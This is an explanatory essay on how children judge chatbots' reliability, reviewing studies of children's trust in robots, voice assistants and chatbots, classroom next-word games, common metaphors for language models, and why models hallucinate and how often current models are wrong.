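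Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, studied this question by changing only how robots were described. Across three studies, 287 American children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that one robot could understand things with its mind, remember, make choices and talk. Another had a "heart" and could feel happy, sad or loving, and a third had a "body" that could feel hunger and pain. The first two studies also included a robot described as having none of these abilities.

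In the second study, children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The "mind" robot averaged 2.0, the "heart" robot 1.6, the "body" robot 1.5 and the one with no abilities 1.0. In the third study, 48 children heard pairs of robots give different names to unfamiliar objects, as in the classic experiment. They believed the "mind" robot over the "heart" robot more often than chance from about age 7.5, and preferred it to the "body" robot from about 8.5. Another 48 children chose which robot's sharing they would copy, and they showed no preference between "mind" and "heart" at any age. By 7 or 8, then, children treat a machine's cleverness as a reason to believe it about facts in particular.

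None of these robots had a record of right or wrong answers, so the description alone changed which ones the older children believed. An adult who says that a chatbot "understands" and "remembers" may therefore raise a child's trust in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Saying that it understands nothing could make the child distrust its correct answers too, although the robot with no abilities may have scored low simply because it sounded useless. The ages are approximate because they come from trend lines fitted to a small group. The experimenter also called the robots "the Mind robot" and "the Heart robot" at each choice, which may have hinted at the answer.

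### Alexa against a teacher

Children also bring expectations about products they know. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 whom they would rather ask about five scientific matters, such as why it rains. In one experiment the children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you", and in the other between the assistant and a teacher. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each and asked whose the child liked. One explanation was circular (it rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet), and the other gave a cause (clouds fill with water and become too heavy). For half of the children the causal explanation always came from the assistant, and for the other half it always came from the human.

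In both experiments, most children preferred to ask the assistant and liked its explanations more. One child explained, "She's more smarter than five billion teachers." The results support a weaker claim than Haber and colleagues' conclusion that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. Quality made little difference to how many children sided with the assistant over another child. But when the choice was between the assistant and a teacher, more children sided with the assistant if its explanations were better. If the teacher's were better, the children split evenly over who was better at answering science questions. Children were also more lenient about circular explanations from the assistant. They tended to rate it as good at explaining even when its explanations were circular, but split evenly on a teacher who gave circular explanations.

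The comparison favoured the assistant, because each child chose the assistant she knew most about, whereas the teacher and the other child were strangers in pictures. The circular explanations were also true, so a child who liked them was not accepting a wrong answer. Haber and colleagues write that 6-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than 4-year-olds did, but the confidence intervals in their table include the possibility of no age difference.

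Familiarity may also explain a disagreement about how trust changes with age. On the podcast Parenting Understood (2025), the developmental researcher Lauren Girouard-Hallam described an "inverse U", in which young children are sceptical of technology, trust peaks at about 7 to 10, and older children become more discerning. The 4- to 6-year-olds who preferred Alexa to a teacher do not seem to fit this pattern, but they were judging a device they knew. In research on 4- to 8-year-olds presented to the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), the younger children were warier of unfamiliar search engines, while the older children trusted familiar and unfamiliar search engines equally.

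Findings about voice assistants apply only roughly to chatbots, and there is less evidence on chatbots as sources of information. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) planned to have 216 children aged 7 to 14 judge answers to health questions. A poster with results, which has the same title, concludes that children prefer to ask people about their health. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but thought it could not have experiences or empathise. Some children still ask AI about their health, as the Australian survey showed.

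### How false facts lead children to check

A child with one chatbot can accept its answer, reject it or look for more evidence, rather than choosing between two speakers. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) examines what makes children look for more evidence.

In the first study, 60 children aged 4 to 6 judged 12 illustrated statements about animals in a touchscreen e-book. Half heard only true statements, and the other half heard eight true ones and four false ones, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The next chapter introduced zorpies, an invented alien species, and claimed that all zorpies have exactly three eyes. The screen showed 20 zorpies, all with three eyes hidden behind dark glasses. The child tapped one to see its eyes, and could then accept the claim, reject it or check another.

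Children who had heard some false animal facts checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for those who had heard only true ones. These averages overstate the difference for a typical child because some of the first group checked all 20. An estimate that gives less weight to extreme values puts the difference at about one zorpie. The effect was still clear when the researchers counted anything above eight as eight, so the most thorough checkers don't account for all of it.

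In the second study, 62 children aged 4 to 7, in five groups of 12 or 13, heard statements about animals, of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% were false, depending on the group. This time the statements appeared as results from a simulated search engine, each in a different voice. The more false statements children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, although the statistical evidence was weaker than in the first study (p = 0.041). Older children, particularly the 7-year-olds, adjusted their checking more to the share of false statements, an age difference that the first study had not found.

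In both studies, when children doubted what they were told about animals, they also doubted what they were told about aliens. In the second study, their doubt also spread from one voice to another. They seem to have judged the source as a whole, though it is unclear whether they thought the source was the e-book or search engine, the touchscreen, or the experimenter.

Extra doubt did not make the children reject the truth. Of the 122 children in the two studies, 115 accepted the correct claim about the zorpies, so under-reliance stayed low. Neither study measured over-reliance, because the claim was never false. Orticio and colleagues simulated what would have happened if some zorpies had contradicted it, based on how many each child in the first study had checked. If two of the 20 zorpies had a different number of eyes, a child who checked two would have a 19% chance of finding at least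 one exception, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. In the simulation, children who checked more zorpies would have caught more false claims, provided that they understood what an exception meant.

Chatbots make checking much harder. The false animal facts were blatant and contradicted the pictures beside them, but a chatbot's wrong figure for the width of Phobos looks just like a right one. A mistake that a child doesn't notice can't make her more careful. Children in the experiments could check a zorpie with one tap, and all the evidence was on the screen. A child using a chatbot has to know where else to look and want to make the effort. If she has asked it only easy questions and heard only right answers, her experience resembles that of the group that checked least. The experiments tested children right after the false statements, so they don't show how long the extra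 caution lasts.

### What an explanation can use at each age

An explanation can do little to help a 3-year-old decide whether to believe a machine. Children this age respond inconsistently even when one speaker is always right and the other always wrong, and "It's usually right but sometimes wrong" describes a mixed record, which is harder to judge. An adult who is present will have to do most of the checking.

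Children aged 4 to 6 can judge a machine by the mistakes they catch it making. In Scientific American, one of the researchers behind the zorpie experiments advises parents to let a child see them question information. An adult can do this with a chatbot's answer about something the child knows well, then show the child how to check the next answer. The demonstration should include right answers, because children in the word-guessing game mostly stopped following a partner after two mistakes in a row. Saying "It can sound sure and still be wrong" is more likely to help once a child has turned 5, and the child will probably need to see an example.

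Explanations for children of about 7 or 8 can begin to distinguish between kinds of question. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi note that children's understanding of different areas of expertise becomes more coherent between 6 and 9. An 8-year-old might therefore be able to use the advice that a chatbot is more reliable on well-known facts than on obscure ones. The robot experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared facts with sharing, not easy facts with hard ones.

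Older pupils may call a chatbot trustworthy without believing its answers. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes children who built their own chatbots, including some they deliberately designed to give wrong answers. Some of the children called such a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while high-school pupils' trust was more conditional. An adult who wants to know whether a 12-year-old believes a particular answer will learn more by asking "Do you think that's right?" than by asking whether she trusts the chatbot.

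## What common explanations lead a child to expect

"It guesses the next word" is close to what a language model does. Teachers have turned this explanation into unplugged activities, in which children act out a computing idea with cards, paper or people instead of a computer. Children also infer things from these games that nobody has told them.

### A class plays the machine

The Goethe-Institut's *The Next-Word Machine* is for groups of 6 to 30 children aged 7 to 11 and takes about half an hour. The leader shows the opening "The cat sat on the …", and the children suggest endings and vote. In the sample result, "mat" gets ten votes, "chair" five, "roof" three and "banana" one. The leader adds the winning word and asks for the next one, repeating this until the group has a sentence like "The cat sat on the mat and watched the door."

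The children then rank four endings for "When it rains, I take my …" and discuss why "sandwich" is unlikely but not impossible. Next, small groups build different sentences from one opening. The last rounds are about meaning and truth. "At night, the moon looks hungry" is grammatical and might suit a poem. "An elephant is smaller than a …" can end with "whale", which is true, or "mouse", which is false. A place name fits "The capital of the Moon is …", although the Moon has no capital.

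These last rounds are the most useful, because the children produce a fluent but false sentence themselves and can see that it is false. But if a child tries the Moon question at home, a current chatbot will probably answer that the Moon has no capital. The leader should mention this beforehand, or the child may decide that the whole lesson was wrong.

The voting is also slightly misleading because the most popular word always wins, so the same children voting again would probably produce the same sentence. The sentences vary only when the children are split into groups, so a child could conclude that a chatbot's answers vary because different people or computers write them.

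### Ten endings and one die

*LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes a version that uses dice. Learners read a few pages of a children's book and tally in a grid which word follows which. To write a sentence, they look up the latest word in the grid, turn its tallies into ranges on a die and roll for the next word. Younger learners use scissors and buckets of cut-out words instead of the grid and dice.

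As a smaller, invented example of the arithmetic, suppose a class finds ten sentences that begin "For breakfast the bear ate" and counts the endings.

| Ending | Sentences | Probability | Numbers on a ten-sided die |
|---|---|---|---|
| honey | 5 | 50% | 1–5 |
| berries | 3 | 30% | 6–8 |
| fish | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| toast | 1 | 10% | 10 |

The first child rolls a 7, so the bear eats berries. The second rolls a 2, so it eats honey. The chance that two rolls give the same ending is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36, so two rolls give different endings almost two times in three. The tallies don't change between rolls. Likewise, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question without having learned anything in between.

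Suppose the class collects ten sentences that begin "Mars has". Nine continue "two moons", and one, from a science-fiction story, continues "three moons". One roll in ten will produce "Mars has three moons", which is as grammatical as the true sentence and sounds as sure. Nobody checks whether the sentence is true. A child who has rolled it has good reason not to treat fluent writing as evidence that someone checked the facts.

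### What the tallies leave out

Swift wants learners to understand that ChatGPT and their hand-built model "work the same way". Both do repeatedly draw a word and add it to the text, but they get the word probabilities in different ways.

The grid in Swift's basic lesson uses only the previous word to choose the next one. After "the", the options are the same whether the sentence is about a bear or a planet, and one hand-built model produced "fish fish red one fish two fish". A further lesson uses the previous two words, which gives better sentences but needs many more rows. Counting soon becomes unworkable as the sequences get longer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, about a hundred times the 10 trillion or so tokens in a large model's training text.

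Most of those sequences are gibberish, but sensible questions can lack tallies too. Probably nobody has ever written "Could my hamster Biscuit see both moons from Mars?", so a grid that looked back over the whole question would have an empty row, and the class couldn't roll for the next word. A language model still produces usable probabilities because it applies the same internal numbers to every sentence, so what it learned from sentences about Martian skies and small animals affects what it writes about Biscuit. A child who takes the grid literally will expect a chatbot to fail on any question that nobody has asked before, and may turn down good help.

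The other omission is post-training. The class's machine is right about Mars nine times in ten because nine of its ten sentences were right. A child could conclude that a chatbot is exactly as reliable as the text it learned from, but post-training also rewards correct answers. One of Swift's optional lessons demonstrates something similar. Learners vote on several outputs, then add a tally to each step in the preferred one and remove a tally from each step in the rejected ones. For a factual question, the class could look up the answer instead of voting. After one correction, "two" would have ten tallies and "three" none. A real model changes far less after each scored answer, but the change can also affect its answers to other questions.

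*Teaching Responsible AI to the Next Generation* (Doan, 2026) proposes leaving post-training until middle or high school. Elementary pupils would learn only about tokens and prediction. They would each guess a missing last word, compare their guesses, and then check a chatbot's answer for grammar, truth and relevance. The checks are a good addition because they show pupils that an answer can sound right and still be wrong. But pupils who aren't told that chatbots are also trained using scored answers will probably think chatbots less reliable than they are, and one extra sentence would be enough to explain this.

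None of these three activities comes with evidence that it improves children's judgement. Doan calls the proposal untested. Swift's workshops reached about 400 people, mostly senior Australian public servants, but nobody tested their understanding before or after. The insight participants expressed most often was that language models are "just" doing probability, "not reasoning, not understanding". Whether "understanding" is the right word is a separate question that making a grid from a picture book can't answer.

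### "It's just autocomplete"

Many children know autocomplete from a phone keyboard, and the Goethe-Institut leader asks about it at the start of the activity. The comparison correctly suggests that a chatbot's answer will appear bit by bit. But a child who has tapped the suggested word twenty times in a row has seen the text turn into nonsense, which rarely happens with a chatbot. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that next-token prediction accurately describes the mechanism but doesn't fully explain a chatbot, which has also had post-training and may have tools. In one example, a language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

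In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues object that "it's just predicting the next token" can explain any output afterwards but doesn't help predict what a model will be able to do. Completing "2 + 2 =" is next-token prediction, and so is supplying the conclusion of a logical argument. A child who hears the phrase therefore learns how the model will produce the answer to her long division, but not whether the answer will be right. If she takes "just" to mean "not very good", she will reject correct answers.

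"Just autocomplete" also suggests that the model never looks beyond the next word. The Goethe-Institut leader tells the children that they made their sentence "without planning the complete sentence", and the discussion questions bring this up again. But even a short sentence takes some planning. Anyone completing "The animal with a trunk is …" has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "elephant".

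Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave sentences like this to five sizes of Qwen-3, a freely available language model. The smallest versions always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when the following word required it. The researchers found activity inside the model that represented the following word, such as "accountant". When they switched that activity off, the model became worse at choosing "an".

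Rhyming requires planning further ahead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and researchers found activity for "rabbit" before that line began. When they suppressed this activity, the model often ended the line with a different rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues found signs of similar planning in 23 open models.

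Other evidence of planning is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen found that even their larger models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no planned rhyme at the line break in small open models, which chose the rhyme as they wrote it. These models were at least a hundred times smaller than the one in the original experiment, so the result doesn't refute the original finding.

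Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and this can also include a plan. It is therefore safe to tell a child that a chatbot "writes one piece at a time", but not that "it never plans ahead".

### "It can only repeat what it has read"

People often give this explanation by comparing the chatbot to a parrot. Lin traces the phrase "stochastic parrots" to a broad critique of large models, which covered where their data come from, what harm their text can do, and the claim that they combine language without reference to meaning. People who repeat the phrase usually mean only the last claim. A real parrot repeats phrases it has heard, so a child will expect the chatbot to do the same.

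She can disprove that in a minute by asking for a poem about Biscuit on Mars. The Goethe-Institut's notes also warn leaders not to suggest that AI simply copies complete sentences. According to Lin, most of what models write recombines patterns from many sources.

A much stronger counterexample comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns rules for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space, and whether every rule of a certain kind must keep the points of some smaller flat slice inside that slice. Claude constructed a rule that does this for no slice except the trivial ones, a single point and the whole space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) re-ran the proof in three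 separate checking programs, and all three accepted it.

Claude could not have copied that answer from earlier work, because nobody had found such a rule. A 2023 paper by the mathematician Per Enflo had argued for the opposite answer. But reading did help. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem nine days before it found the proof. The explanation "it can make new things out of what it has read" fits this case much better than "it can only repeat".

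Some apparent discoveries turn out to be old. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that 14 of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already in earlier papers. That doesn't prove the models copied them, since two people can find the same proof independently. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a clearer case of a model relying on familiar text. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father has died, and a surgeon says "that boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when testers changed the riddle so that the mother had died.

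A model's success on a famous math problem is no reason for a child to put more trust in the answers a model gives her for homework. In the mathematical case, a program checked every step and researchers read the argument, but usually nobody does either for an answer about volcanoes.

A child who believes that a chatbot only repeats what it has read, like a parrot, may trust it too little or too much. She may reject its correct solution to a problem she made up herself, because it can't have read the solution anywhere. She may also accept a fact it invented, because she assumes somebody must have written it down.

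### "It looks up the answer"

The database picture involves the same mistaken inference. It describes a chatbot as storing facts as records, like a library, or finding them on web pages, like a search engine. A child who believes this will expect every answer to have a source and mistakes to come only from missing or faulty records.

Some children do think this way. When students in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) explained how ChatGPT had answered the questions in a guessing game, they most often compared it to "an advanced Alexa" or to search engines, "which are often right these days". They also reasoned that it could not use information that wasn't online. The comparison included a reason to trust the answers, but the study doesn't show that the comparison caused the trust.

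*Ask Me Anything* (2025) found less evidence of the database picture. Children in first, sixth and seventh grade could tick several explanations of how a chatbot made for children answers questions. "A smart computer program that learns from questions and answers" received 24 ticks, an answer that combined clever programmers with internet use received 5, and searching the internet received only 3. The format may explain part of the difference, since a child with a list can choose the option that sounds cleverest, while one who has to find her own words will probably name a product she knows.

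Adults may be passing on to children the idea that ChatGPT works like a database or search engine. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainee physics teachers most often described it as a database, and others compared it to Google. None described a language model in any detail.

The lookup picture is wrong because a model has internal numbers, not stored records. For a well-known fact, the answer looks just like a lookup result, so everyday use often doesn't expose the mistake. A catalogue search for a book that doesn't exist returns no results. A model asked about that book still has a most likely next token, and post-training only sometimes steers it towards "I don't know".

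The best evidence on what common explanations lead people to expect comes from university students, not children. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university about hallucinations. Of the 52 who tried to explain why hallucinations happen, many described a system that searches its "database" and makes something up when it can't find the answer. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Twenty comments blamed the training data, and half of those blamed gaps in it.

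Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that this reasoning can lead students to think that complete data would end hallucinations. But the way models generate answers also causes mistakes about facts that their training text covers well. If future computer engineers think of a chatbot as a database, ten-year-olds may well do so too, but this study can't show that they do.

"It makes something up when it can't find the answer" is still better than the plain database picture, because it prepares a child for false answers. But it suggests that the machine searches first and then notices that it has failed. A child might then expect its tone to change when it makes something up, or think she can ask whether it found the answer or made it up. Some of the engineering students did roughly this when they checked answers by asking the model for its source or how confident it was. But the model generates its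 reply to such a question in the same way as the first answer.

The picture of a chatbot as a database does the most harm when the chatbot invents sources. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about kinds of hallucination concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Suppose a child asks a chatbot without web search for a children's book about Phobos. The reply might give a title, an author, a publisher and a year, all invented. References are easy to imitate because they are among the most regular patterns in written text. A title is likely to follow such a request, a name to follow "by", and a year to follow a publisher.

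A child who pictures the model as a database will take these details as proof that the book exists, because nobody could know the publication year of an imaginary book. It wouldn't occur to her to check. A child who has played the next-word game has a better chance of seeing that the year is just another piece of likely text. The game would help more if the class also invented a convincing book and then looked for it in the school library's catalogue.

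Web search makes the picture partly right, because the answer can then draw on a real source. Lin cites a test in which adding search results improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, by 33% to 49%.

The model still writes the answer, and can stray from the text it was given. One of the engineering students asked for a summary of a scientific paper and got statistics and references that were not in the paper. Even when a link works, the page may not support the sentence beside it.

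Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory: what training left in the model's internal numbers, the text of the current conversation, including any pages the model has just found, and notes or documents the product may store separately. Most children don't need all three. For checking answers, it is enough to tell them, "Sometimes it writes from what it picked up in training, and sometimes from pages it has just found," as long as an adult also shows them how to open a link and look for the fact.

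### Brains, calculators, programs and friends

The table gives a true and a false prediction for each comparison. The column on reliance is a judgement based on the false prediction, because the studies with children mostly recorded ideas the children already had. To measure the effect of a comparison, researchers would have to give different comparisons to different groups of children and count the right and wrong answers each group accepted.

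| Comparison | A true prediction | A false prediction | Likely error | Evidence from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The answer appears piece by piece | Long answers turn into nonsense | Under-reliance | None; reasoning only |
| Parrot | It may repeat a common mistake | It can't answer a new question, or invent a fact | Both | None; reasoning only |
| Search engine or library | With search on, it can find recent news | Every book it names exists | Over-reliance | Some children use it unprompted |
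| Brain | It learned from examples | If it can do hard things, it can do easy ones | Over-reliance | A related description, tested with robots |
| Calculator | It answers fast and doesn't get tired | Its sums are always right | Over-reliance | Some children use it unprompted |
| Program that does exactly what it was told | It usually follows instructions | Somebody wrote and checked each answer | Over-reliance | Some children hold it unprompted |
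| Friend who has read everything | It can talk about almost any subject | It will say when it doesn't know | Probably over-reliance | None; reasoning only |

Adults make several of these comparisons too. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI and sorted 10% of them under "brain", 5% under "library" and 3% under "teacher". The brain comparison is partly right, because training adjusts a model's numbers in response to examples, somewhat as experience changes a brain. But a child's brain, unlike the model, keeps learning during a conversation.

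The word "brain" also suggests the wrong pattern of mistakes. A person who can explain photosynthesis can count the letter r in "strawberry", but language models have often failed at this. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. In the robot experiments, children from about 7 or 8 preferred to believe the robot with a "mind". "Brain" may well have the same effect on trust, though nobody in those experiments used the word.

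The overtrust study offers a little direct evidence about calculators. One student found it "very shocking" when ChatGPT got a maths question wrong, and another pointed out that calculators had been able to do such problems for years. Current models are less likely to make such mistakes in ordinary school arithmetic, and some chatbots can pass a sum to a separate program that calculates exactly. As with web search, the comparison with a calculator is then partly right. It remains a poor guide to word problems, because a calculator doesn't work out which sum the question calls for.

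"A program that does exactly what it was told" resembles the deductive model from the puzzle study, and it fits older software well. But according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people don't program language models directly. The models develop their own strategies during training, and developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do. A child who thinks programmers wrote the answers will expect them to have corrected the mistakes. Even one of the engineering students blamed hallucinations on errors in the code. The explanation also suggests that the model follows instructions exactly, so a child who asks for 50 words and gets 70 may think she typed something wrong.

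The friend who has read everything is the most appealing of these comparisons for a young child, and it conveys that a chatbot can put things in its own words. But no model has read the letter that the child's school sent home yesterday, so "everything" is false. The word "friend" is a bigger problem because it leads the child to expect that a chatbot will, like a good friend, admit when it doesn't know something and remember where it read things.

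One experiment casts some doubt on the idea that friendly descriptions of chatbots make people trust their facts more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), about 470 adults watched a video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The tool group trusted the models' outputs more than the companion group did, with average ratings of 4.77 and 4.31, so calling a chatbot a tool is not necessarily the cautious choice. But the difference was modest, the study didn't test whether people accepted wrong answers, and children may respond differently to the idea of a friend.

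Every comparison fails somewhere, so an adult can make the failure part of the lesson. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) describes teaching by having learners build new metaphors from the ones they were given, so the comparison no longer has to fit well. If a child says a chatbot is like a library, the adult might ask whether a library could lend her a book that nobody has written. If she says it's like a parrot, the adult could ask how a parrot would know what to say about Biscuit.

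## Explaining why a machine that is usually right is sometimes wrong

A child who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may ask why it didn't say it didn't know of one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They trace such answers to both stages of training.

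In pre-training, a model learns things that follow a pattern much more easily than things that don't. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. If the training text gives someone's birthday only once, the model has little to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pre-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so "it read something wrong on the internet" can't be the whole explanation. The proof also doesn't depend on the model predicting one word at a time.

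### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements but earns 0 points, so it ranks lower. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

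Taking points off for wrong answers changes whether it is better to answer or to say "I don't know". The table shows the average score for answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 3 points if wrong | Lose 9 points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

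With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A threshold of *t* needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it. Some exams for people also take marks off for wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

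The argument proves which choice scores best, but it doesn't measure how much of a particular chatbot's guessing comes from how developers score its answers. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than not answering when the search finds nothing useful.

### The same argument as a school quiz

A ten-year-old can follow this without the algebra. The teacher writes ten questions whose answers nobody in the class could know, such as the name of her first pet, and gives five choices for each. One team has to guess every time, and the other has to say "We don't know."

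In the first round, a right answer earns a point and a wrong one scores zero. The guessing team will get about two right, and has roughly a nine in ten chance of beating the other team's zero. In the second round, with ten new questions of the same kind, a wrong answer loses a point. If the guessing team gets two right and eight wrong, it scores minus six, so the team that admits it doesn't know wins with zero.

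The third round keeps the penalty but mixes eight easy questions with two impossible ones, and both teams may choose which questions to answer. The best plan is to answer the easy questions and pass on the impossible ones. Without this round, children might conclude that a good chatbot rarely answers.

Finally, the teacher writes out all ten answers from the third round in the same neat handwriting and asks another class which two are guesses. The class can use the questions to work this out, since a stranger is unlikely to know the name of the teacher's first pet. A child reading a chatbot's reply also has to judge whether the chatbot is likely to know the answer, because guesses are written in the same style as everything else.

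The teacher should add that the scoring happened before the child typed anything. The chatbot doesn't earn points from her, so threatening to take points away won't make it start saying it doesn't know.

### How often current models are wrong

The best chatbots now don't often get easy questions wrong, although an adult may be tempted to say after this quiz that chatbots often make mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The test includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They are probably wrong even less often on easy questions that weren't chosen because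 a model had missed them.

Models scored lower when the researchers required consistency. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a success only if a model was right across the variants and repeated tries. The five best models averaged 86% by this measure, and the weakest of the 12 models in the main comparison scored 19%. A child rarely knows which model her app uses, so an adult can't assume it is one of the best.

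Small error rates also add up. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a child who asks 20 questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Such a model is nearly always right, but it will still tell a child something wrong sooner or later.

Results differ on hard factual questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

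A hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, though a parent who reads "50% hallucination rate" will probably think that half of the model's answers are false. The table shows the difference for three models, per 100 questions. The Opus row is an estimate from the model's overall score. It assumes that each wrong answer subtracts a point, a rule that reproduces both Gemini scores to within a point.

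| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |

Under ordinary school marking, Opus would beat Carbon by 65 to 58, but with a point off for each wrong answer, Carbon would win by 54 to 48. Which of the two models scores higher therefore depends on the scoring rule, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

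Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between the models, so the test is much harder than asking about the moons of Mars. The column of wrong answers therefore doesn't show how often a model would get a child's homework questions wrong.

### When children watched AI fail at easy puzzles

Percentages mean little to a six-year-old, but she can recognise a visible mistake. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a game from coloured-grid puzzles that researchers have also used to study children's mental models. A child who has solved a puzzle can immediately see whether the AI's grid is wrong.

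Twenty-one children aged 6 to 11 played the game in two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp, in small groups with two adults. In the first session they solved puzzles, predicted whether AI could solve them too, and then pressed buttons to see an answer and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the second session they typed hints to help the model.

The children expected the AI to succeed, partly because they found the puzzles easy. A six-year-old said that AI "kind of knows everything", and her group burst out laughing when it got the pattern badly wrong. Two other children were still amazed by its tenth answer after watching it fail nine puzzles.

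Mistakes in the explanations were harder to spot. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that it had kept the corners of a grid white and made a teal frame. A ten-year-old thought the explanation was right and only the grid was wrong, but an eleven-year-old pointed out that the frame needed teal corners. Spotting a mistake in an explanation is closer to what a child faces when she reads a chatbot's answer about history.

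When one group saw a second attempt improve on the first, a boy suggested that the AI was learning, but the third attempt was worse. In another group, a seven-year-old kept pressing the button to show that the answer changed every time, and his eight-year-old partner concluded, "AI just keeps guessing." Hints helped only a little. One group came close by asking for colours alternating with grey on a white background, but yellow was missing, and a further hint listing every colour didn't solve the puzzle. Another group asked for a "donut shape", but that didn't work either.

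The study shows that children as young as six can notice AI's mistakes when they can check them by eye. Dangol and colleagues didn't test whether the children became better at judging other answers, and the study had no comparison group. The children were also used to sessions in which adults invite them to criticise technology. GPT-4o failed so often that they had little practice in accepting right answers, and the seven-year-old who decided that "AI is stupid" would reject many right answers on that basis. The children also had an advantage over GPT-4o, because they saw coloured pictures while it received rows of numbers.

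The best current models can probably solve these puzzles. Dangol and colleagues noted that a newer model, o3, already did better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series that requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments. A teacher who tells the class that a model will fail the older puzzles may therefore see it solve them perfectly.

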